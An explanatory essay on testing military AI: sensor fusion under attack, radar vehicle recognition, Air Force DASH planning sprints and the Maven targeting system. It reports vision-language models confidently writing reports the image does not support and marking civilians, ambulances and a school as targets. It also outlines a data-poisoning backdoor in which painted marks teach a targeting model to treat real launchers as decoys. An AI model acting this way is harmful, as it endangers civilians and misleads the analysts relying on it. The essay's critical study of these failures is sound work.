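Laboratory attackers often have advantages that an enemy would lack. A researcher with a full copy of the model can calculate which change to an object will cause the most errors and try thousands of variants, while an enemy may not know which model a drone carries. But an enemy may capture a drone with its software intact, and Cao's objects also worked against fusion algorithms other than the one they were designed for. The blur in Zhou's experiment required no knowledge of the model.

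### Checks between sensors

One proposed defence is to compare the sensors before combining them. Zhou and colleagues suggest a measure of this form:

disagreement = |camera distance − radar distance| / (camera error + radar error)

Suppose the camera places a truck at 800 metres, give or take 40, and the radar places it at 1,000 metres, give or take 10. The 200-metre difference is four times the combined margin of 50 metres, which is too large to blame on ordinary error. The system could then give less weight to the unreliable sensor or, in a severe case, switch to the other one.

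It is hard to tell which sensor is unreliable, because a distorted image and a false radar return can produce the same number. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the scene from the previous moments and checking which sensor departs from the prediction. They have not tested any of this, so its benefit is unknown. A check for disagreement would also miss an object that misleads both sensors in the same way.

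Another defence is to train a model on examples of attacks. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which training against attacks on one sensor could make a model more vulnerable to attacks through another. The researchers proposed training against attacks on several sensors together. The survey also describes MMCert, a method from 2024 that gives a mathematical guarantee against attacks up to a certain size. Its developers tested it on videos of human activities and on food images, which are very different from images of a missile launcher.

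### Infrared and visible light from drones

*Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (Chen, Bin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to military use. The team, from China's National University of Defense Technology, assembled 13,353 pairs of infrared and visible images taken from drones flying at 80 to 300 metres. The images show 11 types of civilian vehicle in sun, rain, snow, fog and darkness.

The best detector with visible images alone scored 50.7 out of 100, and the best with infrared alone scored 52.5. A plain fusion model scored 58.4, and the team's own model, which weights the two cameras differently for each image, scored 63.1. Using both cameras helped because each detected some types of vehicle much better than the other. For tank trucks, visible images scored 18.2, infrared 83.3 and the team's model 86.1. For excavators, the scores were 47.5, 12.0 and 49.0, in the same order. The team's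 model usually roughly matched or beat the better camera, but for trailers it scored 42.5, against 46.2 for infrared alone.

Adding a second camera did not always improve results. Five of the eight existing fusion models in the comparison scored below the best infrared-only detector. Fusion may not be the cause, because the models also differ in other ways.

Bad weather remained a problem even for the best model, which scored 71.2 under cloud, 53.4 in snow, 41.3 at night and 32.6 in fog. Its score also fell with height, from 67.0 at up to 120 metres to 50.3 above that. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fog result may reflect the varying density of the fog. Their breakdown by weather compares fused models only with one another, so it doesn't show how much the second camera helped in fog.

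An analyst who sees a poor result may also struggle to tell which camera caused it. *EGM-Det* (2026) points out that most fusion networks learn only from whether the final detections are right. This training does not indicate which sensor is more reliable at a particular spot. In drone images, that can change sharply with light, clutter and target size.

### When a sensor is missing

*Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) measured the effect of one camera failing completely. The test used pairs of infrared and visible street images, and either camera was equally likely to fail.

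The fusion detector CAFF-DINO scored 85.5 with both cameras, 77.3 when one camera's image was missing from a fifth of the pairs, and 42.8 when one was missing from every pair. A detector built for a single camera scored 80.6 on infrared images and 70.9 on visible ones. A system that loses one of its two sensors can therefore perform much worse than a system built to use only one.

Training on incomplete pairs helps. The two best detectors trained this way still scored about 76 with one camera always missing. That is roughly the average of the two single-camera scores, so keeping two separate detectors and switching to whichever camera still worked might have done about as well. The method also matters, since another detector designed for missing sensors fell from 84.7 to 53.3.

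*On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2025) illustrates the errors behind such scores. A detector trained without simulated sensor loss missed four pedestrians who were fairly easy to see. The same design, trained with simulated loss in 60 percent of cases, gave consistently good results in the examples shown. Both experiments removed a camera cleanly and at random, which an enemy would not do.

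### Hidden objects and models that describe images

Camouflage can work against more than one sensor. Li and colleagues list a 2026 study of clothing whose pattern evades detectors that combine visible and thermal images. A net over a truck poses a somewhat different problem because it covers part of the object instead of adding a pattern that disrupts detection.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, also have trouble with partly hidden objects. *RRS-10K* (2026) tested them on rare scenes in satellite and aerial images. The models recognised the general scene fairly reliably but were much worse at finding a particular object from a description, and they performed poorly when noise or an obstruction degraded the image.

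*SenseBench* (2026) tested 29 such models on damaged overhead images. Performance fell especially sharply when an image had several kinds of damage at once, such as haze, blur and compression in a drone image. The models also often wrote confident reports that the image did not support. An analyst cannot tell from a fluent report that the image behind it was blurred. These benchmarks appeared in May and July 2026, and newer models may do better. Neither benchmark gives a detection rate for launchers under netting.

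### Vehicles in radar images

A high test score may be a poor guide to performance in a new place. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) examined MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle that has been the main public test for over 25 years. His network classified 99.1 percent of the vehicles correctly. When he blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and retrained the network, it still classified 73.3 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

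The network could do this because the ground around each type of vehicle looked similar in the training and test images. Researchers had reported this weakness in MSTAR as early as 2004. Shaya found the same weakness in a newer collection of radar images showing 40 civilian vehicle types in several kinds of terrain.

He used this newer collection to measure distribution shift. A network trained on two simple scenes identified 96.8 percent of vehicles in new images from those scenes, but only 22.8 percent in three other scenes. When he trained and tested it with everything except the vehicle blanked out, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent. So the unfamiliar background had been misleading the network, but removing it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images reached only 16.8 percent in the new scenes.

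Accuracy also depended on the angle of view. With a small training set of fixed size, it averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. A vendor's claim of over 90 percent accuracy, like the one for the satellite product in the launcher case, is hard to interpret without knowing where and from what angle the test images were taken.

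Real images of an enemy's launchers are scarce, so engineers may generate synthetic ones from 3D models. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) warns that the vehicles seen in operations may differ significantly from those models. Even extra fuel drums or a new net could cause another distribution shift.

### Retraining and lost skills

The usual response to distribution shift is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. This takes far less data than training a model from scratch. But fine-tuning changes the same internal numbers that encode the model's existing skills, so learning to find launchers in wet woodland can make it worse at finding them on dry ground.

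An overall score can hide this loss. Suppose a test has 900 launchers on dry ground and 100 in woodland. The old model finds 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, or 840 in total. After fine-tuning, it finds 85 percent and 80 percent, or 845 in total. The total barely changes, although the model finds 45 fewer launchers on dry ground and 50 more in woodland. Engineers can reduce the loss by mixing old examples into the new training data, and testers can detect it by scoring each condition separately.

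Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types from a new angle, but left out images of ten other types from that angle. The new angle was 45 degrees from the old one. With no training images from the new angle, the network had correctly identified 22.4 percent of the images of those ten types. After training on the 30 types, it identified only 9.0 percent correctly and labelled 89.5 percent as one of the 30, apparently because it had learned to associate the new angle with those types.

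Each network started from a model trained on ordinary photographs and learned the images from both angles together, so the study did not test updating a fielded model. But an army could easily create the same imbalance. If its engineers collect hundreds of woodland images of ordinary trucks and none of launchers, the new model may classify a launcher in the woods as a truck. Testers could miss the problem, because the network in the study identified 68.6 percent of the 30 familiar types correctly from the new angle. Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever its angle is far from those in the training data for any candidate type. This rule does not require a better network, but he did not measure how many errors it would prevent.

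### Adjustment during use

A model can make some adjustments during use and still be tested before approval. The drone model built by Chen and colleagues changes the weight of each camera from image to image, but the rule that sets the weights stays fixed, so testers can try it in fog, snow and darkness before anyone relies on it. Weighting based on the images alone raised the score from 58.4 to 60.5. Training the model to recognise conditions such as weather and light raised it further, to 63.1.

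A model that keeps learning in the field is harder to test. With no analyst to label new images, it may treat its own confident answers as correct and train on them. If it confidently mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, it will become more confident that the next timber lorry is a launcher too. Two drones that started with identical software may also differ after a month in different places, so a test of one no longer covers the other.

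Li and colleagues describe backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in its input. One method is to poison the training data, and an army that trains on footage of enemy vehicles lets the enemy influence that data. The neighbour in the launcher case could paint the same mark on all its decoys. Analysts would correctly label them as decoys, and the model would learn that the mark means "decoy". If the neighbour then painted the mark on its real launchers, the model could mistake them for decoys, even though it would have passed every test that used the earlier footage.

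A record of where each training image came from makes it easier to remove suspect data later. Testing on images from a different source can reveal a false clue that the training images share. Shaya recommends reporting how well a network does with only the background and with only the vehicle, which takes two extra training runs per test. This would expose a false clue in the surrounding ground, but not a mark painted on the vehicle.

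Approval rests on tests of a particular version under particular conditions. If a system completes 300 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below 1 percent. That result does not apply to a version retrained the following week, even if engineers changed it only to recognise a new kind of net. To make the same claim for the new version, testers would have to repeat the 300 tests, and run another 300 for each further condition they wanted to cover, such as fog or woodland.

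## Military exercises and trials

Exercises extend laboratory testing by adding trained staff, deadlines and a simulated war. The US Air Force has published unusually specific results from a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The experiments tested planning more than perception, because the software worked from simulated battlefield data and briefing documents and did not have to detect objects such as trucks in radar images.

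The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each DASH sprint in 2025 covered one of them. Companies sent programmers, and the host unit, the 805th Combat Training Squadron, added a team. The users were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from control centres. Americans and Canadians took part in DASH-1, and British personnel joined them in DASH-3.

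| | Task | People alone | With software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | List possible and permitted actions | Baseline run | Decisions seven times faster | Errors similar to human errors |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Errors similar to human errors, but some options unworkable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

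### How much faster?

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of DASH-1, written by an Air Force public affairs employee. The crews first handled a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Besides the gain in speed, the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone. But the crews always used the software second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

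Reports of the speed gain in DASH-2 differ. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold improvement. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared plans per second instead and reported a 400-fold gain. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. DefenseScoop does not explain how he calculated this, but an airman in its report put the manual process at about ten minutes, so the human baseline seems to have varied too.

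The press and the Air Force also used different words for what the software produced. Major General Robert Claude, who gave reporters the 16-minute and eight-second figures, spoke of courses of action. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* describes the task as choosing the best available weapon for a target and leaves courses of action to the next experiment. A list of suitable weapons contains much less than a full plan with routes, timing and supporting aircraft.

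Henley said the software was about as accurate as people. Claude was more cautious, and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without taking account of cloud. Both statements can be true, because software can match the human error rate and still produce some plans that would fail. Claude attributed such errors to the two-week limit on programming and expected later versions to do better.

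None of these speed figures clearly includes the time a person needs to check the machine's work. Suppose 70 percent of a tool's plans are workable, which is roughly what one company's software achieved in DASH-2, and an expert needs two minutes to check each plan. Checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. But if the expert stopped at the first workable plan, she would check only 1.4 plans on average, which would take about three minutes, so the software would still save a great deal of time.

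This depends on her spotting the bad plans. If she accepts every good plan but misses half of the bad ones, about 18 percent of the plans she approves will be unworkable. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors, like the one with the infrared weapon, are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. With three minutes per problem, nobody could read them all, so beyond a certain point extra options add little, and the order in which the software ranks them matters far more than the total. Ohlund projected that one correction to an algorithm would have raised a company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

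### The best machine and the typical human

In DASH-3, six industry teams and one Air Force team built tools to generate courses of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best reached "97% viability and tactical validity". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the standard.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but Henley does not say who scored them. Neither account says how many plans the evaluators scored, what made a plan viable, or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. If a plan counted as viable whenever it stayed within the fuel, range and time limits in the briefing documents, software that checks every limit would have a large advantage, even if an experienced commander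 would have thought its plans unwise.

The comparison also sets the best tool against typical human output. Picking the best tool after the test exaggerates its ability, because the top score usually reflects some luck. If all seven tools had a 75 percent chance of producing a viable plan each time, and the evaluators scored 20 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 87 percent on average. Luck probably can't explain a gap of 97 to 48, but a fairer comparison would set the average tool against the average crew, or the best tool against the best crew. Neither account gives the figures needed to do this.

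An air force wants to know about the best tool because it would buy that one. It could retest the top-scoring tool on new problems, with new crews, to see how much of its lead remains.

Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a drifting navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also put the crews under stress and had them work with unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. People and software received the same documents, about 20 pages that included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, but people under pressure forgot or misremembered some of the material.

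The winning company had also prepared its data unusually well. Its staff had standardised the figures, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The 97 percent result therefore partly reflects human work done before timing began, and it may fall if intelligence arrives in a new format during a battle.

The DASH simulations also did not fully include weather, although Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH-2 involved cloud. In DASH-3, organisers manually added effects such as airfield closures and delays. The high score is therefore poor evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described.

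First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her figure is an impression of how complete a plan was rather than a measurement of viability, but it suggests that crews still had work to do on plans that might have passed the test. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

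### Joining several tools together

Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force's framework requires for an executable plan, Ohlund told Breaking Defense. If software did each step with 97 percent reliability, and errors at each step were independent, 67 percent of plans would have no errors. People who check the work between steps could raise that figure, though each check would take time.

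*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a May 2026 Air Force experiment that linked the three functions from the 2025 sprints. One tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons and other means available, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies' products exchanged data through a government-owned program. A captain said that with the software his team could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one a week earlier.

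That is the experience of one team, which had also practiced for a week. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled those of the earlier sprints. The most solid result is that tools from competing companies could work together in one process, so the Air Force could replace a poor tool without rebuilding the whole system.

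There is less public evidence on other countries' planning software. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean design study, finds that published evaluations of complete systems remain limited because of military and commercial secrecy. It also warns that planning depends on an accurate assessment of what the enemy is likely to do. If that assessment is wrong, software may quickly produce a plan that is workable but unsuited to what the enemy actually does.

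### Twenty people against two thousand

The US Army's best-known claim for AI is that it reduces the number of staff needed for targeting. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, a decision support system that American forces have since used in combat. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff and that many regard as the most efficient in American military history.

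Probasco's team based its research on interviews and a visit to one exercise in June 2023. The study describes how the army built the system but gives no measure to support the word "match", such as targets per hour or the share of targets correctly identified. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated the comparison but cited the same study, so it is not independent confirmation.

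The two head counts may not cover the same work. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers in exercises. A count of the targeting cell leaves out their work and that of satellite operators and others who supplied data. The Iraq cell also faced a real enemy, while the corps practised against simulated and firing-range targets.

Even so, a large saving in staff is plausible. Without the software, soldiers collected images, asked for permission and matched weapons to targets largely by hand. Maven highlights images for analysts and passes each request through the chain of command to the firing unit. In one earlier trial, reported in Army Times' *Army’s ‘Scarlet Dragon’ uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*, the forces searched 7,200 square kilometres and dropped two bombs on range targets. Unlike the DASH experiments, this trial tested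 the whole process up to weapon impact.

The corps also wants to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. This figure is a goal rather than an exercise result. If 20 people divided the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, even if nobody had to consult a colleague.

The most useful finding from Scarlet Dragon may be that changing weather made an algorithm less accurate. Soldiers noticed the problem and helped developers improve the algorithm. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen. The exercises followed a 90-day cycle of development and testing, so the corps could find such faults before a war and check the corrections in the next exercise.

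### Aircraft and swarms

Flight trials can test whether software trained in simulation can control a real aircraft. In April 2024, the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced that AI had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. The jets came within about 600 metres of each other at around 1,900 kilometres an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights, and officials did not disclose who won.

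The trials partly address the doubt about the Heron Systems program, which beat human pilots only in simulation. Software of this kind can evidently manoeuvre a real fighter at close range within safety rules. But the X-62A had no radar at the time, and the AI reportedly relied on position data that its opponent sent over a data link. A real enemy would not transmit its position, so the trials tested flying and tactics more than perception.

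The Air Force is also developing crewless fighters to accompany piloted ones. Two of them, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. Those flights did not show how well the aircraft would fight or cooperate.

Australia, Britain and the United States have tested cooperation between machines under their AUKUS security pact. In a British trial in April 2023, a mixed group of air and ground vehicles detected and tracked military targets. The partners exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while drones were in the air, which leaves little time to test the new versions. A trial in Australia later that year exposed robotic ground vehicles to electronic and laser attack, which is closer to wartime conditions. The public announcements of both trials described capabilities but gave no error rates from which to judge reliability. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making*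 (2026) mentions further AUKUS trials in 2024 but gives no results.

### The case for speed and coordination

Speed matters most when a target will soon disappear. If a launcher will leave in ten minutes, a staff that needs 19 minutes to make a plan will be too late, however good the plan is. Software that produces a mediocre plan in one minute leaves nine minutes to check and improve it.

The whole operation will often speed up by a smaller proportion than planning does. If the only suitable aircraft is 40 minutes away, cutting planning from 19 minutes to one reduces the total time by about 30 percent, from 59 minutes to 41. Software may help more in such a case by finding a closer aircraft.

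Software may also find options that a specialist would overlook. A staff sergeant in DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Captain Steven Mohan, another participant, said that a strike may need two aircraft with different weapons, an intelligence aircraft and a data link, and that finding the whole combination by hand is slow. Software can search all the combinations and keep track of every entry in a spreadsheet, while people decide whether the result makes sense.

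This case holds if a fast first draft by software, competently checked, is better than a slow draft written by hand, even if the software is not a better commander than a person. Judging by the exercises, this is quite likely for well-defined tasks with good data.

### Scripts, shared data and grading one's own work

The exercises give much weaker evidence of how the software would perform against an enemy who adapts. The 805th squadron's own staff wrote the scenarios for the July 2026 sprint. These scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. In the same article, Ohlund said the programme was "moving beyond simple, reactive scenarios" towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. In war, an enemy may learn which routes or weapons the software prefers and set a trap, and could also place decoys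 to draw the best weapons away from real targets.

The data were also more complete and reliable than wartime data would be. In DASH-3, organisers supplied the probability that each weapon would defeat a given target. In a war, staff would have to estimate many of these figures, and jamming could delay or corrupt the reports that the software needs. A plan can score 97 percent against the data in a briefing package and still fail because a launcher listed there was a decoy. To measure how the planning tools handle such problems, testers would have to connect them to real sensors and let an opposing team interfere with both.

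Another weakness is that the Air Force itself sponsored and hosted the DASH experiments, evaluated the plans and wrote the press releases. In May 2026, developers sat directly behind the operators, who both evaluated the tools and helped to shape them. In July, companies could see measurements of each run in real time. Such close feedback is a sensible way to improve a prototype, but it allows developers to tune software to the test. Henley's account of the July sprint gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

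Some of the best criticism came from Claude and Ohlund, and the sprints were meant to help the Air Force write requirements, not to approve weapons, so there is no need to suspect bad faith. A decision to field a system calls for a separate test, with unseen scenarios and evaluators who gain nothing from a good result.

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees realistic tests of major weapon programmes. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, from 94 people to about 45, and to end its contractor support. He justified the cut by saying that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and he estimated savings of more than $300 million a year.

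The armed services have their own test agencies, and removing duplicate work could speed up testing without making it worse. But those agencies answer to the leaders of the services that want the weapons, while the director reports to the defence secretary and Congress. The cut also came as the services were adopting software that changes every few weeks, which adds to the testing work.

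## Targeting platforms used in war

American forces used the Maven Smart System in exercises of the 18th Airborne Corps and then in combat in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Iran. Israel has used its own systems, the Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. Nobody scores the results in war as the Air Force did in Las Vegas, and most published figures are counts of targets rather than errors.

### From data feed to strike

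By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data feeds to Maven, including satellite images, radar, infrared and location data from intercepted communications. The feeds arrive in different formats, so the software converts them into a common structure. An analyst can then pull up a radar image and an intercepted call that concern the same truck.

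Detection models, trained on at least four million hand-labelled pictures, search the images for military objects. On the screen, yellow outlines mark possible targets and blue ones mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. The outlines appear on the same map as aircraft movements, supplies and the locations of key personnel. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems.

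An analyst who thinks a yellow outline is a real target can nominate it. Operators then approve or reject the nomination in a program called the Target Workbench and rank the approved targets by priority. To pair a target with a weapon, the software compares weapons systems by how close they are, how well they suit the task, how long they would take to arrive and what they are carrying. At a conference in 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click" and demonstrated a tool that recommends which bombers and munitions to assign to which targets.

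Once a person has approved a strike, Maven can send the decision directly to the unit or weapon that will carry it out. Probasco's 2024 study of the 18th Airborne Corps divides the process into six steps, from identifying a target to firing at it, and reports that Maven can perform four of them. After these six steps comes damage assessment, in which analysts examine new images of the site and decide whether the target needs another strike. Public accounts describe this stage in much less detail than the earlier ones, although an army needs to know which targets were wrong to correct its software.

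### What language models added

The first Maven models found objects in pictures. In late 2024, the Pentagon began adding Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, to Maven, which later offered several competing models. Staff can use them to analyse documents, build assistants for particular tasks and check whether they may share a report with an ally.

Language models also became more involved in choosing targets. The Washington Post reported that Maven used Claude to suggest, locate and rank targets during the 2026 war with Iran. Stanley credited a different model, xAI's Grok, with helping American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Both accounts may be true, since one operation can use several models, but outsiders cannot tell which model ranked which target.

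Stanley also said that Grok processed the equivalent of about 1.5 billion words a day for Maven. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take 12,500 people an eight-hour day, so staff can check only a small part of it.

Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the American government, said in September 2025 that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. It is unclear whether this happened. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) reports remarks that Stanley and another senior official made about Maven three months after that deadline. The reported remarks covered users, strikes and a shortage of secure computing power, but not the machine-generated intelligence.

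### From drone video to 100,000 users

Project Maven started in April 2017 with the narrower task of helping analysts search drone video. By December its staff had labelled 150,000 images, and the first models were in use. Google, an early contractor, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over much of the work.

In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in 2020, software found a tank in a satellite image, a person approved the target and rocket artillery hit it. The sequence took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. Later reports put the targeting process at under a minute. In 2022 the United States used Maven to give Ukraine the locations of Russian equipment. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Central Command moved the system from exercises into combat, and in February 2024 it helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq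 and Syria.

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. That status gives a system a lasting place in the budget. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, treats the March memo as having already given Maven that status, but Harper describes it as an order to make the transition. Harper's article, published eight days before the deadline, does not say whether the transition was complete.

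James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, told the conference Harper covered that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. The journalist Katrina Manson, author of a book on Maven, had reported close to 25,000 in March. Mazol and Manson may have counted users differently. In 2024, Central Command had about 13,000 Maven accounts, but only about 2,500 people logged in at least a few times a week. If the same proportion held across the armed forces, 100,000 accounts would mean about 19,000 regular users.

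### How many targets?

Published figures for Maven's speed range from 80 to 1,000 targets an hour and from 1,000 to 5,000 a day, but they measure different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 an hour, up from 30 | A senior targeting officer | His estimate of the targets he could decide on, with and without Maven |
| 1,000 an hour | The 18th Airborne Corps | A goal for good decisions, including rejections |
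| About 1,000 a day, up from under 100 | Manson | Targets the process could handle after computer vision arrived |
| 5,000 a day | Manson | The same after language models arrived |
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | The Washington Post | Targets struck on the first day of the Iran war |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Stanley | Targets struck in the Iran campaign |

The corps's goal is also reported as 1,000 recommendations an hour, which makes it sound like a measured output of the software. At that rate, Maven would handle 24,000 targets a day. American forces in Iran struck an average of about 340 a day, because they also needed aircraft, munitions and approvals. Stanley himself asked whether American supply chains could support such a campaign for months or years.

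The officer estimated that a person spends 45 seconds on each target with Maven and two minutes without it. At 45 seconds each, eight officers on eight-hour shifts could review 5,000 targets in a day. If each review took five minutes, the army would need 52 officers. A high daily total can therefore come from more reviewers or shorter reviews, and the total alone does not show which.

The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target or only that an operator saw the target on Maven's map. The figure shows how widely American forces use Maven, but not how many of those targets people would have missed without it.

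### Accuracy

In the best-known accuracy figures, which Manson reported in 2024, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and under 30 percent in bad conditions. The earliest models were worse. According to Manson's book, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), they detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 percent. One would expect this from the laboratory results on distribution shift.

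A tool that is less accurate than its user can still help. If analysts find 84 percent of tanks, Maven finds 60 percent, and their misses are independent, Maven would find 60 percent of the tanks the analysts missed. Together they would find nearly 94 percent. In practice they would probably do less well, because a tank under a good camouflage net is hard for both to detect. The analysts would also have to reject Maven's false alarms, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many there are.

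These percentages no longer describe the system, because its developers have retrained the detection models many times. In 2025 the government signed a contract worth up to $708 million for further image labelling. But the officials who announced 100,000 users and 13,000 targets did not, in Harper's account, give an error rate. Even if only 2 percent of the 13,000 targets were wrong after human review, American forces would have struck 260 wrong targets.

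A November 2026 test gives newer figures, but for general language models that can read images, not for Maven. The American evaluation firm Vals AI showed 14 of these models about 200 drone views of a simulated battlefield in eastern Ukraine and asked them to pick targets. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that several models repeatedly marked civilian vehicles, ambulances and medics as targets. The test also included satellite images of a school in Minab, Iran, that an American strike had hit in February. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 percent of the standard trials.

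Actualno's *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели* says that Anthropic's models did worst in the test and that OpenAI's were among the best but also made errors. Anthropic replied that the uses tested broke its rules, and that the results measured image recognition rather than performance in military operations. Vals AI itself says the test does not measure accuracy in combat, since these models are too slow to guide a drone in flight. Maven's dedicated detection models may do much better or worse. The result is still a reason to test general models separately before they rank targets.

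### The case for better precision

Supporters argue that such systems protect civilians as well as speeding up strikes. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". An officer who sees the target, friendly troops and no-strike zones on one map is less likely to overlook a hospital than one who must consult several systems. Additional sensors can correct a mistaken identification, and officers can use the time saved on routine searching to check targets.

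Whitworth at first suspected that Maven gave too little attention to the principles of targeting but later called it important work, which is some evidence in its favor. Israeli officers have also defended software that estimates how many civilians remain in a building before a strike. A senior military source told The Guardian that the software was "very accurate" and displayed the result as green, yellow or red.

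An accurate estimate of civilian harm does not limit how much harm a commander is willing to accept. Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 questioned Israel's claims of precision by pointing to the widespread destruction of urban areas with heavy explosive weapons. An army can also use the time the software saves to carry out more strikes rather than more checks. To show that the software makes war safer for civilians, the armed forces would have to publish the rate of civilian harm in comparable strikes with and without it.

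### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026) attempted such a comparison in *Maven's dawn* for Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm. According to Manson, Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared the strikes that Airwars attributed to American forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The table shows the results, as given in Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

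| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so a change from one in seven to slightly more than one in five could well be chance. One unusually deadly strike could also noticeably change the number of deaths per strike.

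Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Private contractors also took on a larger role.

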